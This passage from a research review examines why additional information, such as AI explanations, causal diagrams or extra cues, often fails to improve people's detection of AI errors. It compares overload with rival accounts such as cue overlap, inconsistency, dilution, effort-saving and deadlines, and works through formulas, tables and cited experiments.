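| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Reasons for the AI's choice | Only with difficulty | No clear change |
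| Cohen and colleagues, law questions | Reasons about every option | Yes | Better |
| Kunar and colleagues | The share of cancers the aid finds | Hardly | Misses unchanged, more false alarms |
| Irons and colleagues | A defence of the answer instead of the article | Hardly | Much worse |
| Warren and colleagues | Explanations as well as source documents | Little beyond the documents | No clear change |
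| Marusich and colleagues | A narrative based on facts already shown | Hardly | Probably worse |
| Müller and colleagues | A box around the supposed fault | Only for the marked spot | Better if well placed, worse if misplaced |

The amount of information is a poor predictor of how well people perform. People caught more errors with a whole article than with an explanation, and more with comments on four options than with only an answer. Two small additions, a sentence about accuracy and a red box in the wrong place, each made people worse at a task. Only the drop in performance from medium to long answers in Friedman and colleagues' small study looks like an effect of length.

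Whether an explanation helps people check the AI's answer accounts for the results better. It fits the large harm in Irons and colleagues' study, the benefit on the law questions and the lack of change in the fact-checking study. It also explains why the same saliency map can expose a biased classifier but fail to help a doctor.

It clearly fails in two cases, however. The weights in the apartment-price experiments showed exactly why the model overvalued a third bathroom, yet people who saw them corrected the mistake less. Friedman and colleagues' participants had an even easier way to catch errors, since the reasoning was sound and the conclusion contradicted it. Some noticed, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But participants in the short and long groups still accepted most of the wrong answers. Evidently, people don't always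 check an answer when they have the means to, perhaps because checking takes effort or because the reasoning reassures them.

The table's third column may also reflect hindsight, because it is easy to call an explanation useful once it has helped. The inverted U is open to the same circular reasoning. The comments on the law questions might have looked like clutter if the students who read them had done badly. A fairer test would have independent judges rate the explanations for usefulness before participants saw them.

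An experimenter could also vary the length and usefulness of explanations separately. Some participants would see a short passage that contradicts a wrong answer, and others would see the same passage surrounded by accurate but unhelpful sentences. Two more groups would see short and long explanations without such a passage. If quantity matters, the padding should make people worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones even when the useful passage is there. If only usefulness matters, the passage should help about equally with or without the padding.

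## Other explanations of the same findings

Extra information can fail to help people, or make them judge worse, without exceeding what they can process. The cues may repeat one another. People may use them erratically, let weak ones reduce the influence of strong ones, or overlook the part that matters. They may also decide that checking an AI system's answer isn't worth the effort. Several of these can happen at once, and some could be how overload worsens judgement.

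### Cues that repeat one another

A horse that has won its last few races has usually recorded fast times too, so a handicapper who knows about the wins learns little from the times. Cues overlap when they correlate with one another as well as with the criterion. Suppose each of *k* cues has a correlation of *r* with the criterion and ρ with every other cue. The best possible combination of them then has a correlation with the criterion of

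$$R_e = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho + \dfrac{1-\rho}{k}}}$$

The expression under the square root is proportional to the variance of an average of *k* equally correlated items. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses it to calculate how much a panel of judges gains from extra members. Averaging cancels errors specific to each judge or cue, but not the errors they share.

If each cue correlates 0.5 with the criterion and 0.7 with every other cue, the best possible prediction correlates 0.50 with the criterion using one cue, 0.57 using five and 0.59 using forty. No number of such cues would raise the correlation above 0.60. If the cues were uncorrelated with each other, four of the same strength would predict the criterion perfectly.

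Another way to express the loss is as the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives this number as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ], so five of these cues are as informative as 1.32 independent ones, and forty are as informative as 1.41. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another.

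The extra cues can look more useful than they are. In a teaching simulation in *Psychology 454*, Revelle (2016) doubled the number of overlapping predictors from six to twelve, which raised the true multiple correlation only from 0.37 to 0.39. But when he fitted regressions with twelve predictors to a sample of 128 simulated people, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.62, because the regressions also fitted chance variation. Experimenters should therefore test extra cues on new cases to find out whether the cues could have helped people.

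Explanations of AI answers can overlap with what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies by estimating how much the explanations could add to the information people were already using. When people judged whether a review was positive or negative, nearly all types of explanation added almost nothing, and they did not improve people's decisions. In a study of deception detection, all three types reliably helped.

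Overlap between cues explains why accuracy can stay flat even when the judge uses them properly. It cannot explain a fall in accuracy on its own, because extra cues never make someone who uses them properly less accurate. It also helps explain rising confidence, which the overload argument does not address. Suppose a person hears the same 70% reliable forecast from three people and treats the three reports as independent. If wet and dry days are equally common, her confidence will rise from 70% to 84% and then to 93%, while her accuracy stays at 70%.

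### Using the cues inconsistently

People can also know roughly how much each cue matters but apply that knowledge unevenly, so that they judge the same case differently on different days. The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker put in its usual form in 1964, separates this problem from the quality of the cues:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between a person's judgements and the criterion. $R_e$ is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear combination of the cues. $R_s$ is consistency, which measures how closely a linear model of the person's judgements fits them. $G$ measures how well that model matches the best linear combination. The last term covers any useful part of the person's judgement that neither linear model captures, such as spotting an informative combination of cues.

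If a judge weights the cues correctly on average (*G* = 1) and has no such extra insight (*C* = 0), her achievement is $R_e$ multiplied by $R_s$. The table shows what happens if her consistency falls from 0.9 to 0.8 as the number of cues grows from five to forty. Each cue again correlates 0.5 with the criterion.

| Correlation between cues | Number of cues | Best attainable | Consistency | Achieved |
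|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

In the first pair of rows, her judgement gets worse even though she has more information. In the second pair, she loses just as much consistency but her judgement improves, because the new cues overlap less and so add more information. A loss of consistency is therefore more likely to make her judgement worse when the cues overlap more. When the cues correlate 0.7, she does worse with forty cues than with fewer if her consistency with forty falls below 0.87.

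Slovic's handicappers are the best example, since their first and second rankings differed more when they had more variables. There is also good evidence that inconsistency generally makes people less accurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted linear models to the diagnoses of clinical psychologists and found that the models were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves. Such a model keeps the psychologist's own weights, good or bad, but applies them the same way every time.

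Inconsistency may be a rival explanation to overload or the mechanism by which overload harms judgement. A handicapper who can't keep forty figures in mind may consider ten of them on one occasion and a different ten on the next. In that case overload causes his inconsistency, and the lens model equation measures how much it harms his judgement. But people are also inconsistent when they don't know what weights to use and keep trying new ones. Handzic's students may have done this as they tried to learn from each day's ice-cream sales. More time or a notepad should help the handicapper, while the students would gain more from being told how much each cue matters.

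$R_s$ alone can't show whether a person judges inconsistently, because a linear model may fit their judgements poorly even if they follow take-the-best perfectly. Asking people to judge the same cases twice, as Slovic did, measures consistency more directly.

### Weak details that dilute strong ones

In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley described what they called the dilution effect. People who had useful information about someone made less extreme predictions when they also had details of little or no use. In one experiment, social-work students judged how likely various clients were to be child abusers, and irrelevant facts about a client weakened the effect of the relevant ones.

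If people averaged evidence instead of adding it up, irrelevant facts would make their judgements less extreme. Suppose one fact about a man makes it 80% likely that he has committed fraud, and three others, such as his taste in music, have no bearing on it. By Bayes' rule, the irrelevant facts leave the probability at 80%. Someone who counts each irrelevant fact as pointing to 50% and averages all four figures arrives at 57.5%.

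She would still say that he is probably guilty, so her accuracy on a yes-or-no question might not suffer. Her accuracy would suffer when she compares people about whom she knows different amounts. Suppose a second man's file contains one relevant fact pointing to 90% and three irrelevant ones, which she averages to 60%. She would wrongly consider him less suspicious than a man whose file contains only a fact pointing to 80%.

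Useless cues do more damage to judgement when they vary from case to case. If one cue correlates 0.6 with the criterion, and a person averages it equally with three others that correlate with nothing, her judgements will correlate only 0.3 with the criterion. This could be why people got worse at detecting lies when they rated extra cues in the studies by Verschuere and colleagues.

Limited capacity is an unlikely cause of dilution, since the effect appears with only a handful of short facts. Laziness is also unlikely, since Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger reported in 1989 that people who expected to justify their predictions to someone else, and so presumably thought harder, showed more dilution. One interpretation is that people assume an experimenter has a reason for mentioning each fact, so conscientious people try to use them all. Later work by Tetlock, Boettger and Jennifer Lerner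 supported this interpretation by showing that the effect could disappear when people learned that some of the information might be irrelevant.

Dilution does not easily explain other results in this field. It should make people less confident, but the handicappers and the football experts became more confident. It can also improve predictions that are too extreme to begin with, as those of Peterson and Pitz's participants may have been. In the apartment-price experiments, eight weights should have diluted the evidence of an odd layout more than two did, but there was no sign of this.

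### Failing to find the part that matters

A person may have plenty of attention but not know where to direct it. The main evidence for this comes from the causal-diagram experiments by Samantha Kleinberg's team.

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people how a new college student could avoid gaining weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, less time with friends and less television. With no further information, 88.8% chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. The share was lower among people who also read a short text about the causes of weight gain (82.7%) or saw the same causes in a diagram (80.1%).

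The diagram was small, and a similar one helped people with a less familiar problem. On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, people who did not have the disease were right 69.9% of the time without a diagram and 86.6% with one. Those who had the disease seemed to do worse with the diagram, but there were only 23 of them and the difference was not significant. Zheng and colleagues concluded that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe.

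In a repeat of both experiments, confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy. On the weight question, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% with a diagram. On the diabetes question, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without the disease. So new information doesn't always make people more confident, especially when it contradicts what they believe.

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested what makes a diagram useful. Some of their questions were about body weight, and others covered twelve topics such as saving for retirement, buying a house and raising money online for a cat's dental surgery. A complex diagram of one of these topics had 12 factors and up to 16 links between them. A simple diagram showed only the links that led to the correct answer. A highlighted diagram was the complex one with those links in orange, and a "simple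 plus" diagram added two factors to the simple one. Different people took part in each experiment.

| Questions | No diagram | Complex | Highlighted | Simple plus | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68.3% | 68.1% | n/a | n/a | 84.1% |
| Twelve topics | 59.0% | 60.4% | n/a | n/a | 72.5% |
| Body weight | 65.4% | 61.5% | 75.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Twelve topics | 65.8% | 65.1% | 81.1% | n/a | n/a |
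| Twelve topics | 54.0% | 58.6% | n/a | 63.3% | 74.6% |

The earlier diagram about weight made people do significantly worse than they did with no diagram. The complex diagrams did not, but they didn't help either. Highlighting the relevant links made them useful.

Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that combining the diagram with prior knowledge is not the main difficulty. If it were, the highlighted and complex diagrams should have been equally hard to use, since they contained the same information. The simple plus diagrams are even better evidence against an explanation based on quantity, because adding just two factors lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, to a level that did not differ significantly from the complex diagrams. For overload to explain this, people's capacity would have to be so low that they reach it with a few boxes and arrows.

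A weakness of these experiments is that the simple and highlighted diagrams also gave people a strong hint. People were told that orange marked the most important information for the question, and the orange links led to the answer. Someone could have picked the option that best matched the orange boxes without thinking about causes. The simple plus diagrams would have undermined this strategy by adding boxes that matched a wrong option.

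Highlighting was also less successful on an unfamiliar topic. When people answered questions about an alien dance contest, they were much more accurate with simple diagrams than with complex ones (81.4% against 62.6%). Highlighting raised accuracy only from 56.2% to 62.0%, which was not statistically significant, and Kleinberg and Marsh don't know why. If people's only problem were finding the relevant links, highlighting them should have helped here too.

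In the last experiment, 800 people chose how much information to see on each topic. They asked for the complex diagram only 14% of the time. They were right 69.7% of the time when they chose the complex diagram and 80.2% of the time when they chose the simple one. Some of this gap could come from differences between the people who chose each diagram. People who were more confident overall were slightly less accurate.

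A more recent study also points to prior beliefs. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) had 337 people answer four questions about health and money and explain their reasoning. Participants were right 61.6% of the time with no extra information, 53.5% with a text and 50.1% with a diagram. Many drew on their own preferences or assumptions, for example that a student already gets enough exercise by walking to class. People did best when they relied entirely on the information provided or entirely on their own knowledge, and had more trouble when the two only partly agreed. The study was exploratory, and the reasons people wrote down may not be what decided their answers.

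Both difficulties may be real. A person may overlook the relevant link in a large diagram, or may disbelieve it in a small one. Neither difficulty requires more information than she can process, though an overloaded reader would presumably find the relevant part harder to locate.

### Checking only when it is worth the effort

The explanations so far concern people who try to use the information, but someone working with an AI system can also skip it and accept the system's answer. This is sensible if checking takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose the system is wrong one time in five, a check always reveals the right answer, and each correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking then earns an extra 10 cents on average. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking earns an extra fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

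Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI system whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the system's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the advice was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

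In the first study, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), where checking the route saved little effort compared with solving the maze. The route reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 by 50). The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, but did not find one.

The second study replaced the drawn route with written directions (such as "left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow on a maze. People given these directions accepted more wrong answers than people given the drawn route, and about as many as people given no explanation. In the third study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. However, only 15 people saw this version, and the colour change came close to marking the error for them.

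Overload could explain these three studies too, because written directions are harder to hold in mind than a line. The fourth study is more helpful because it varied the bonus for each correct maze between one cent and 50 cents, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. A higher bonus doesn't increase anyone's memory capacity or make a maze smaller, so some of the people who missed mistakes for one cent were evidently able to catch them. In the fifth study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to use and when the mazes were harder.

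A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a line through a wall proves there is a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations in some other studies failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. *WebXAII* (2025) rebuilt their procedure in open software, which should make it easier to repeat.

Newer experiments give mixed support to the idea that easier checking helps. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) reports a study in which 125 people looked for errors in a language model's solutions to mathematical problems. They detected 73.5% of the errors when the reasoning was ordinary text, and between 80.6% and 85.6% when they could explore it in one of three interactive displays. The most successful display showed the reasoning as a graph.

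In the experiment in *HoT* (2025), on the other hand, checking became easier but not better. A language model highlighted the facts in each question that its reasoning relied on, and people had up to two minutes to decide whether its answer was correct. The highlights saved them about 15 seconds per answer, nearly a quarter of their time. They accepted more of the correct answers (84.5%, against 78.8% without highlights) but recognised fewer of the wrong ones. It seems that the highlights made the answers look well supported, so people used the effort they saved to finish sooner.

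People may also misjudge the effort involved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of using AI for simple tasks. If they misjudge the effort, they could skip a check that would have been worthwhile even by their own standards.

Two theoretical papers suggest that the effort of checking is only part of the explanation. In the simulated workplace of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), workers copy their colleagues' habits. Making checks easier did not by itself reduce the losses from relying on AI in the wrong cases, but when workers could see their colleagues checking, nearly everyone began to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers with limited time and attention. A worker who has too little time and attention to do the task herself and is not good at checking hands the task to the AI and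 accepts the result, although she would otherwise have avoided using the AI.

In that model, people who lack capacity behave as if they were saving effort. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters have to vary rewards and capacity separately, which is one reason to study people under deadlines. If a bonus removes the harm from extra information while the time available stays the same, people were saving effort. If they try harder but still do worse with the extra information, limited capacity is more likely.

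A desire to save effort does not easily explain the apartment-price results. Looking at the apartment's layout took the same effort whether or not people could see the model's weights. Showing the weights would have discouraged checking only if it made the model seem more trustworthy or made people feel they had already done enough.

### Losing a sense of control

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose that an AI system's explanations can wear down people's sense of control over their decisions. When a person reads that the system considered factors she had missed, she starts to question her own judgement. These doubts take up her working memory, and when the load becomes too great, she feels less in control and eventually gives up.

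Their model treats the sense of control as a quantity that drifts up or down with some random variation. The rate of drift depends on the amount of information, *I*:

$$\mu(I) = \mu_0 - \beta I - \gamma I^2$$

The constant μ₀ represents the natural recovery of the sense of control, and the other two terms represent its loss from processing explanations. With invented values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 per minute for the three constants, recovery and loss balance when *I* is 1. When *I* is 2, the sense of control falls by 4% a minute on average, to 67% of its starting level after ten minutes. People disengage when it falls to a threshold, which is lower for those with more working memory, so they stay engaged longer.

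Margondai and Mouloua derive five predictions, including that people will disengage sooner when explanations are more detailed, and suggest ways to test them, such as asking people every 30 seconds how much control they feel they have. So far they have supported the theory only with mathematics and simulations. The simulations can't show that too much information harms decisions, because the model is built on the assumption that decision quality rises and then falls as information increases. Their prediction that differences between people will keep growing over time also needs correcting, because by their own formula these differences eventually shrink if control falls quickly.

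The theory also doesn't fit missed AI errors well. Margondai and Mouloua mostly use "disengagement" to mean that people stop using the AI system or accept less of its advice. People who did that would be less likely to repeat its mistakes, whereas those with the clear apartment-price model followed it too closely. The theory would explain overreliance better if people who felt less in control deferred to the system instead. A direct test would measure people's sense of control and their accuracy throughout a task, and vary their sense of control without changing the information they receive. If accuracy fell with more information while the sense of control stayed the same, that would count against the theory.

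### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the effects of three changes on accuracy or error detection. "Easier to use" means people receive the same information in a form that takes less work, such as a summary instead of raw figures or a drawn route instead of written directions.

Highlighting should help under most of these explanations, so showing that it works tells us little about the cause. A more informative test is whether the benefit grows with the amount of information, as the overload explanation predicts, or is just as large with only a few extra items. The right-hand column distinguishes the explanations better, particularly if the experimenter also varies the reward for being right.

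| Explanation | Relevant information added | Useful part highlighted | Same information made cheaper to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Helps up to a limit, then hurts | Helps most when there is a lot of information | Helps most when there is a lot of information |
| Overlap between cues | Helps little, never hurts | No change | Saves time but doesn't improve accuracy |
| Inconsistent weighting | Hurts if the loss of consistency outweighs what the cues add | Helps if people then rely on the same cues every time | Helps if a tool does the combining |
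| Dilution | Weak cues make judgements less extreme, and may make them less accurate | Helps if people stop counting the weak cues | No change if people still average in the weak cues |
| Failure to find the relevant part | Even a small distracting addition hurts | Helps even when there is little information | Helps only if the relevant part becomes easier to find |
| Saving effort | Helps only if it makes checking easier | Helps if it shortens the check | Helps if the information can expose errors, and a higher reward also helps |
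| Loss of control | Past a threshold, people disengage sooner | Helps if it reduces the mental load | Delays disengagement |

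## How limits on response time test the explanation

A deadline changes how much time people have without changing what they see, so an experimenter can vary the time allowed and the number of cues separately. If people miss mistakes because they can't take everything in before they have to answer, extra cues should do more harm when time is short. The other explanations mostly predict a different result.

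### Two amounts of information and two deadlines

Suppose an AI system has made a mistake, and one of the cues on a person's screen reveals it. She reads the cues in random order and spends one second on each. She has a 90% chance of catching the mistake if she reads the revealing cue and a 30% chance if she doesn't, because the system's answer may look odd anyway.

With two cues and four seconds, she reads both and catches the mistake 90% of the time. With eight cues and four seconds, she reads only half of them, so she has an even chance of reaching the one that matters, and she catches the mistake 60% of the time. With eight seconds, she can read all eight cues, and her detection rate returns to 90%. For *n* cues and *t* seconds, the rate is

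$$\text{detection} = 30\% + 60\% \times \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n}\right)$$

The six extra cues lower her detection rate by 30 percentage points under the short deadline but do not change it under the long one. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the extra cues depends on the deadline.

Using more than two deadlines makes the test stricter. With eight cues, the formula gives 45% at two seconds, 60% at four, 75% at six and 90% from eight seconds onwards. With sixteen cues, the curve would not level off until sixteen seconds. An experimenter who has measured how fast people read can therefore predict where the curve will level off before seeing any judgements, which avoids the circular reasoning that the inverted U makes easy.

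### What the other explanations predict

The results change if something other than time limits the reader. In the table, the memory-limited reader can keep only four cues in mind. The anchored reader starts from the AI's answer and needs time to move away from it. Her 70% under the short deadline is an invented figure.

| What limits the reader | 2 cues, 4 seconds | 8 cues, 4 seconds | 2 cues, 8 seconds | 8 cues, 8 seconds |
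|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Memory | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| She stops after any two cues | 90% | 45% | 90% | 45% |
| She uses take-the-best, with the revealing cue at the top of her list | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing, because the extra cues all repeat the revealing one | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| She reads only two cues to save effort | 90% | 45% | 90% | 45% |
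| Anchoring on the AI's answer | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

A memory limit harms judgement equally under short and long deadlines, unless the reader uses the extra time to reread. If she rereads, her results will look like those of someone limited by time rather than memory. An experimenter can prevent this by showing each cue once, for a fixed time.

Someone who always stops after two cues out of habit gets the same results as someone who stops to save effort, and both will usually answer well before the deadline. A bigger reward should distinguish them. The person saving effort will read on, and her results will change to those in the first row (60% at four seconds and 90% at eight), while the person stopping out of habit will stay at 45%.

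Overlap between cues helps a reader under a short deadline only if the extra cues repeat the one that matters. If they repeat the useless one, she will do as badly as anyone else who reads one cue per second. Overlap is a property of the cues, so it can occur with any of the limits on the reader.

Anchoring makes a deadline harmful whether people have two cues or eight, so an experiment that varies only the deadline can't distinguish anchoring from too little reading time. Nearly all the experiments on AI advice and time pressure vary only the deadline.

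### How deadlines change which cues people use

Unlike the toy reader, which picks cues at random, people under time pressure can choose what to leave out. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used simulations to show that heuristics take far fewer mental steps than weighing every attribute of every option, and are only slightly less accurate. They then had people make choices using a screen where each piece of information stayed hidden until the person uncovered it. People relied more on heuristics when time was short, according to *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026).

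Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage reported a similar shift in 2008. As time pressure increased, people moved from weighting and adding up the cues to a rule like take-the-best. Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun note in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (2022) that this happened whether the experimenters limited the time or penalized slow answers. People who are only penalized for slowness can still take as long as they like, so their shift was a decision about how to use their time. A change of strategy under a deadline therefore doesn't prove that people have reached the limit of what they can process.

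Lindig-León and colleagues had 16 people sort panels of abstract symbols into two classes within one, three or five seconds. Three arrangements of symbols served as cues, though one turned out to be useless. People used both useful cues when they had five seconds, but relied almost entirely on the better cue when they had one second.

Participants were right 64% of the time with five seconds to respond and 52% with one. Ignoring the weaker cue can't account for most of that drop. Using both cues perfectly would give 80% accuracy, and using only the better cue would give 72%, based on how often it appeared in each class. People who scored 52% must also have failed to spot the symbols, pressed the wrong key or answered too late. A deadline can reduce accuracy in several ways at once, and neglect of cues may not be the most important.

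*Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Satisficing Decision Making*, Oh's 2017 doctoral dissertation at Duke University, describes three experiments with even shorter deadlines. Participants saw two stimuli and chose the one more likely to win. Each stimulus had four features, such as its colour and shape, and participants learned from wins and losses how much each feature mattered. After practising, they worked with a limit of two or three seconds and then with a much shorter one.

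| Experiment | Longer limit | Best option chosen | Shorter limit | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 74% | 0.75 seconds | 72% |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 71% | 0.5 seconds | 64% |
| 3 (separate pictures) | 3 seconds | 74% | 0.75 seconds | 63% |

In the first experiment, people's choices were best described as using all four features when they had two seconds, but only the best three when they had three quarters of a second. Ignoring the fourth should reduce accuracy very little, since someone who uses the other three perfectly still picks the better option 97% of the time. *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (2016), an article on this research by Oh, Beck, Egner and colleagues, calls the strategy "Drop-the-Worst".

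If people drop the least useful cues first, time pressure harms them less than in the toy case, where they lost a random selection. But the evidence that they ignored the worst feature is mixed, and Oh calls it equivocal. On 16 trials at each deadline, the two stimuli differed only in that feature, so anyone who ignored it would have had to guess. People chose correctly on 58.9% of these trials with two seconds and 59.6% with the shorter limit, so accuracy did not drop. Oh reports that 30 of the 43 participants did no better than chance under the shorter limit, but with only 16 trials, a person needs at least 12 correct answers to score reliably above chance.

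Oh checked whether people had simply run out of time. On the trials used for this check, they answered after an average of 0.48 seconds, well within the 0.75-second limit, and Oh takes this as a sign that they had not. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since anyone facing such a limit has to leave time to press the key. The short deadline also always came last, so practice may have hidden some of its harm.

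The third experiment showed each cue as a separate picture. The same 0.75-second limit lowered performance by about 11 percentage points, compared with one or two when the cues were features of a single shape. Without time pressure, people took about 1.1 seconds with separate pictures and 0.7 with a single shape, so the limit was tighter for separate pictures. The time needed to read a cue evidently depends on how it is displayed.

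### Reading many cues at once

The toy case assumes that people read cues one after another. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch challenged this assumption in 2008. When all the information was in plain view, most of their participants weighed all the cues together instead of using take-the-best, and could do so in about 1.5 seconds. Glöckner and Betsch proposed that people do this automatically, through a network in which the cues and options strengthen or inhibit one another until one option dominates.

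Their later work, as Atun and colleagues describe it, found that adding a cue could make people answer faster, provided it made the information as a whole more consistent. This result is even harder to reconcile with serial reading, because if each cue takes a fixed time to read, an extra one can only slow people down or make no difference.

Atun and colleagues looked for serial reading in a task with numbers. Fifty-four participants in Paris chose the better of two job candidates, each rated from 1 to 9 on three, four or five qualities. Participants were told how important each quality was. They took about 1.5 seconds and were right 84% of the time. Depending on the number of qualities, the choices of between 63% and 69% of participants fitted a weighted average better than take-the-best.

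Someone who considered only one quality per choice, and considered the more important qualities more often, would appear to weigh them all when an experimenter analyzed many of her choices together. But she would answer faster when the candidates differed sharply on individual qualities, whatever the overall gap between them. Atun and colleagues found no such pattern in the answer times of people whose accuracy was low enough to allow this explanation. Most of them seem to have combined the ratings.

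Participants became slower, less accurate and less confident as the number of qualities rose, which is consistent with overload. The time limit also rose, from three seconds to five, so the experiment did not vary the amount of information and the deadline independently. The choices also became harder for a reason unrelated to attention, because differences between candidates tend to cancel out when a score averages more ratings. With the weights in this experiment, the typical gap between two candidates' averages is about a fifth smaller with five qualities than with three, so small errors would cause more wrong choices.

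These results weaken the assumption that reading time grows in proportion to the number of cues, at least for single digits or simple symbols in a tidy table. If the toy reader could take in eight cues at a glance, the short deadline would do her no harm. But people can't read a paragraph of explanation or a source document at a glance, so the time limit more plausibly explains missed errors when the extra information is prose than when it is a few numbers, such as a model's weights.

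### Time pressure and the order of advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. A simulated AI recommended a medicine each time and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the advice immediately, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

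In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half of them also saw timers, including one for a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien. In the table, relying too much on the AI means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or inferior. An inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy.

| Support | Relied too much, no timers | Relied too much, timers | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers |
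|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | n/a | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

When timed, people who saw the AI's advice first accepted many more of its poor answers (p = 0.008). But their accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy fell by 15 points among people without AI. Relying on the advice was therefore a fairly sensible way to cope with the time pressure.

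In the first experiment, where the same people worked with and without timers, this form of overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, and the difference was not significant. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which would have hidden part of the effect. Giving different deadlines to different people is therefore a better design.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendation acts as an anchor, and that people in a hurry stop adjusting their answer too soon. Two earlier studies support this idea. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people saw an AI prediction at the start and moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people gave their own answer first and were more likely to accept the AI's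 advice when they had more time to reconsider. In both studies, people with less time stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. A lack of reading time alone would not explain why the order matters so much.

Swaroop and colleagues found more overreliance under time pressure among people who gave their own answer first, although anchoring on that answer should have reduced it. The increase was small, however, and the timers limited the time for the first answer as well as for deciding whether to change it.

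*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* offers a way to calculate how people fall back on a default. In it, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave 30 people puzzles to solve in 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The less time people had, the more their choices resembled their general habits, such as picking whichever solution had most often been right. In the model that Ortega and Stocker fitted, the probability of choice *y* in situation *x* is proportional to

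$$P(y)\,e^{\beta U_x(y)}$$

where *P*(*y*) is the habit, *U* is how good the choice is in this situation, and β grows with the time available. Ortega and Stocker did not study AI advice, but suppose a person is in the habit of accepting 80% of an AI's answers, and that rejecting the present one is better by one unit of *U*. With no time to think (β = 0), she accepts it 80% of the time. With β at 1, she accepts it 60% of the time, and with β at 2, 35%. A deadline makes her miss more mistakes here even though the number of cues never changes.

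### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Deadlines can also affect experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. They had ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round.

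The average weight the experts gave to the AI's estimate rose slightly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). An expert whose own estimate was 20% when the AI's was 50% would give a final answer of about 34% at the first weight and 36% at the second.

The increase in deference may also have been justified. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with it. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, and 0.48 was the right weight for an unhurried expert to give the AI, then the right weight for an expert whose errors are 13% larger would be 0.54. The exact match with the observed weight is partly luck, and both assumptions may be wrong. Still, people should give more weight to advice when their own judgement becomes less reliable, so an increase in deference under a deadline is not always a bias.

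The countdown did not make experts more likely to abandon a good answer for a bad one. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which an expert working alone had placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. There were 19 such cases in 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 in 280 without. In these cases, the final answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

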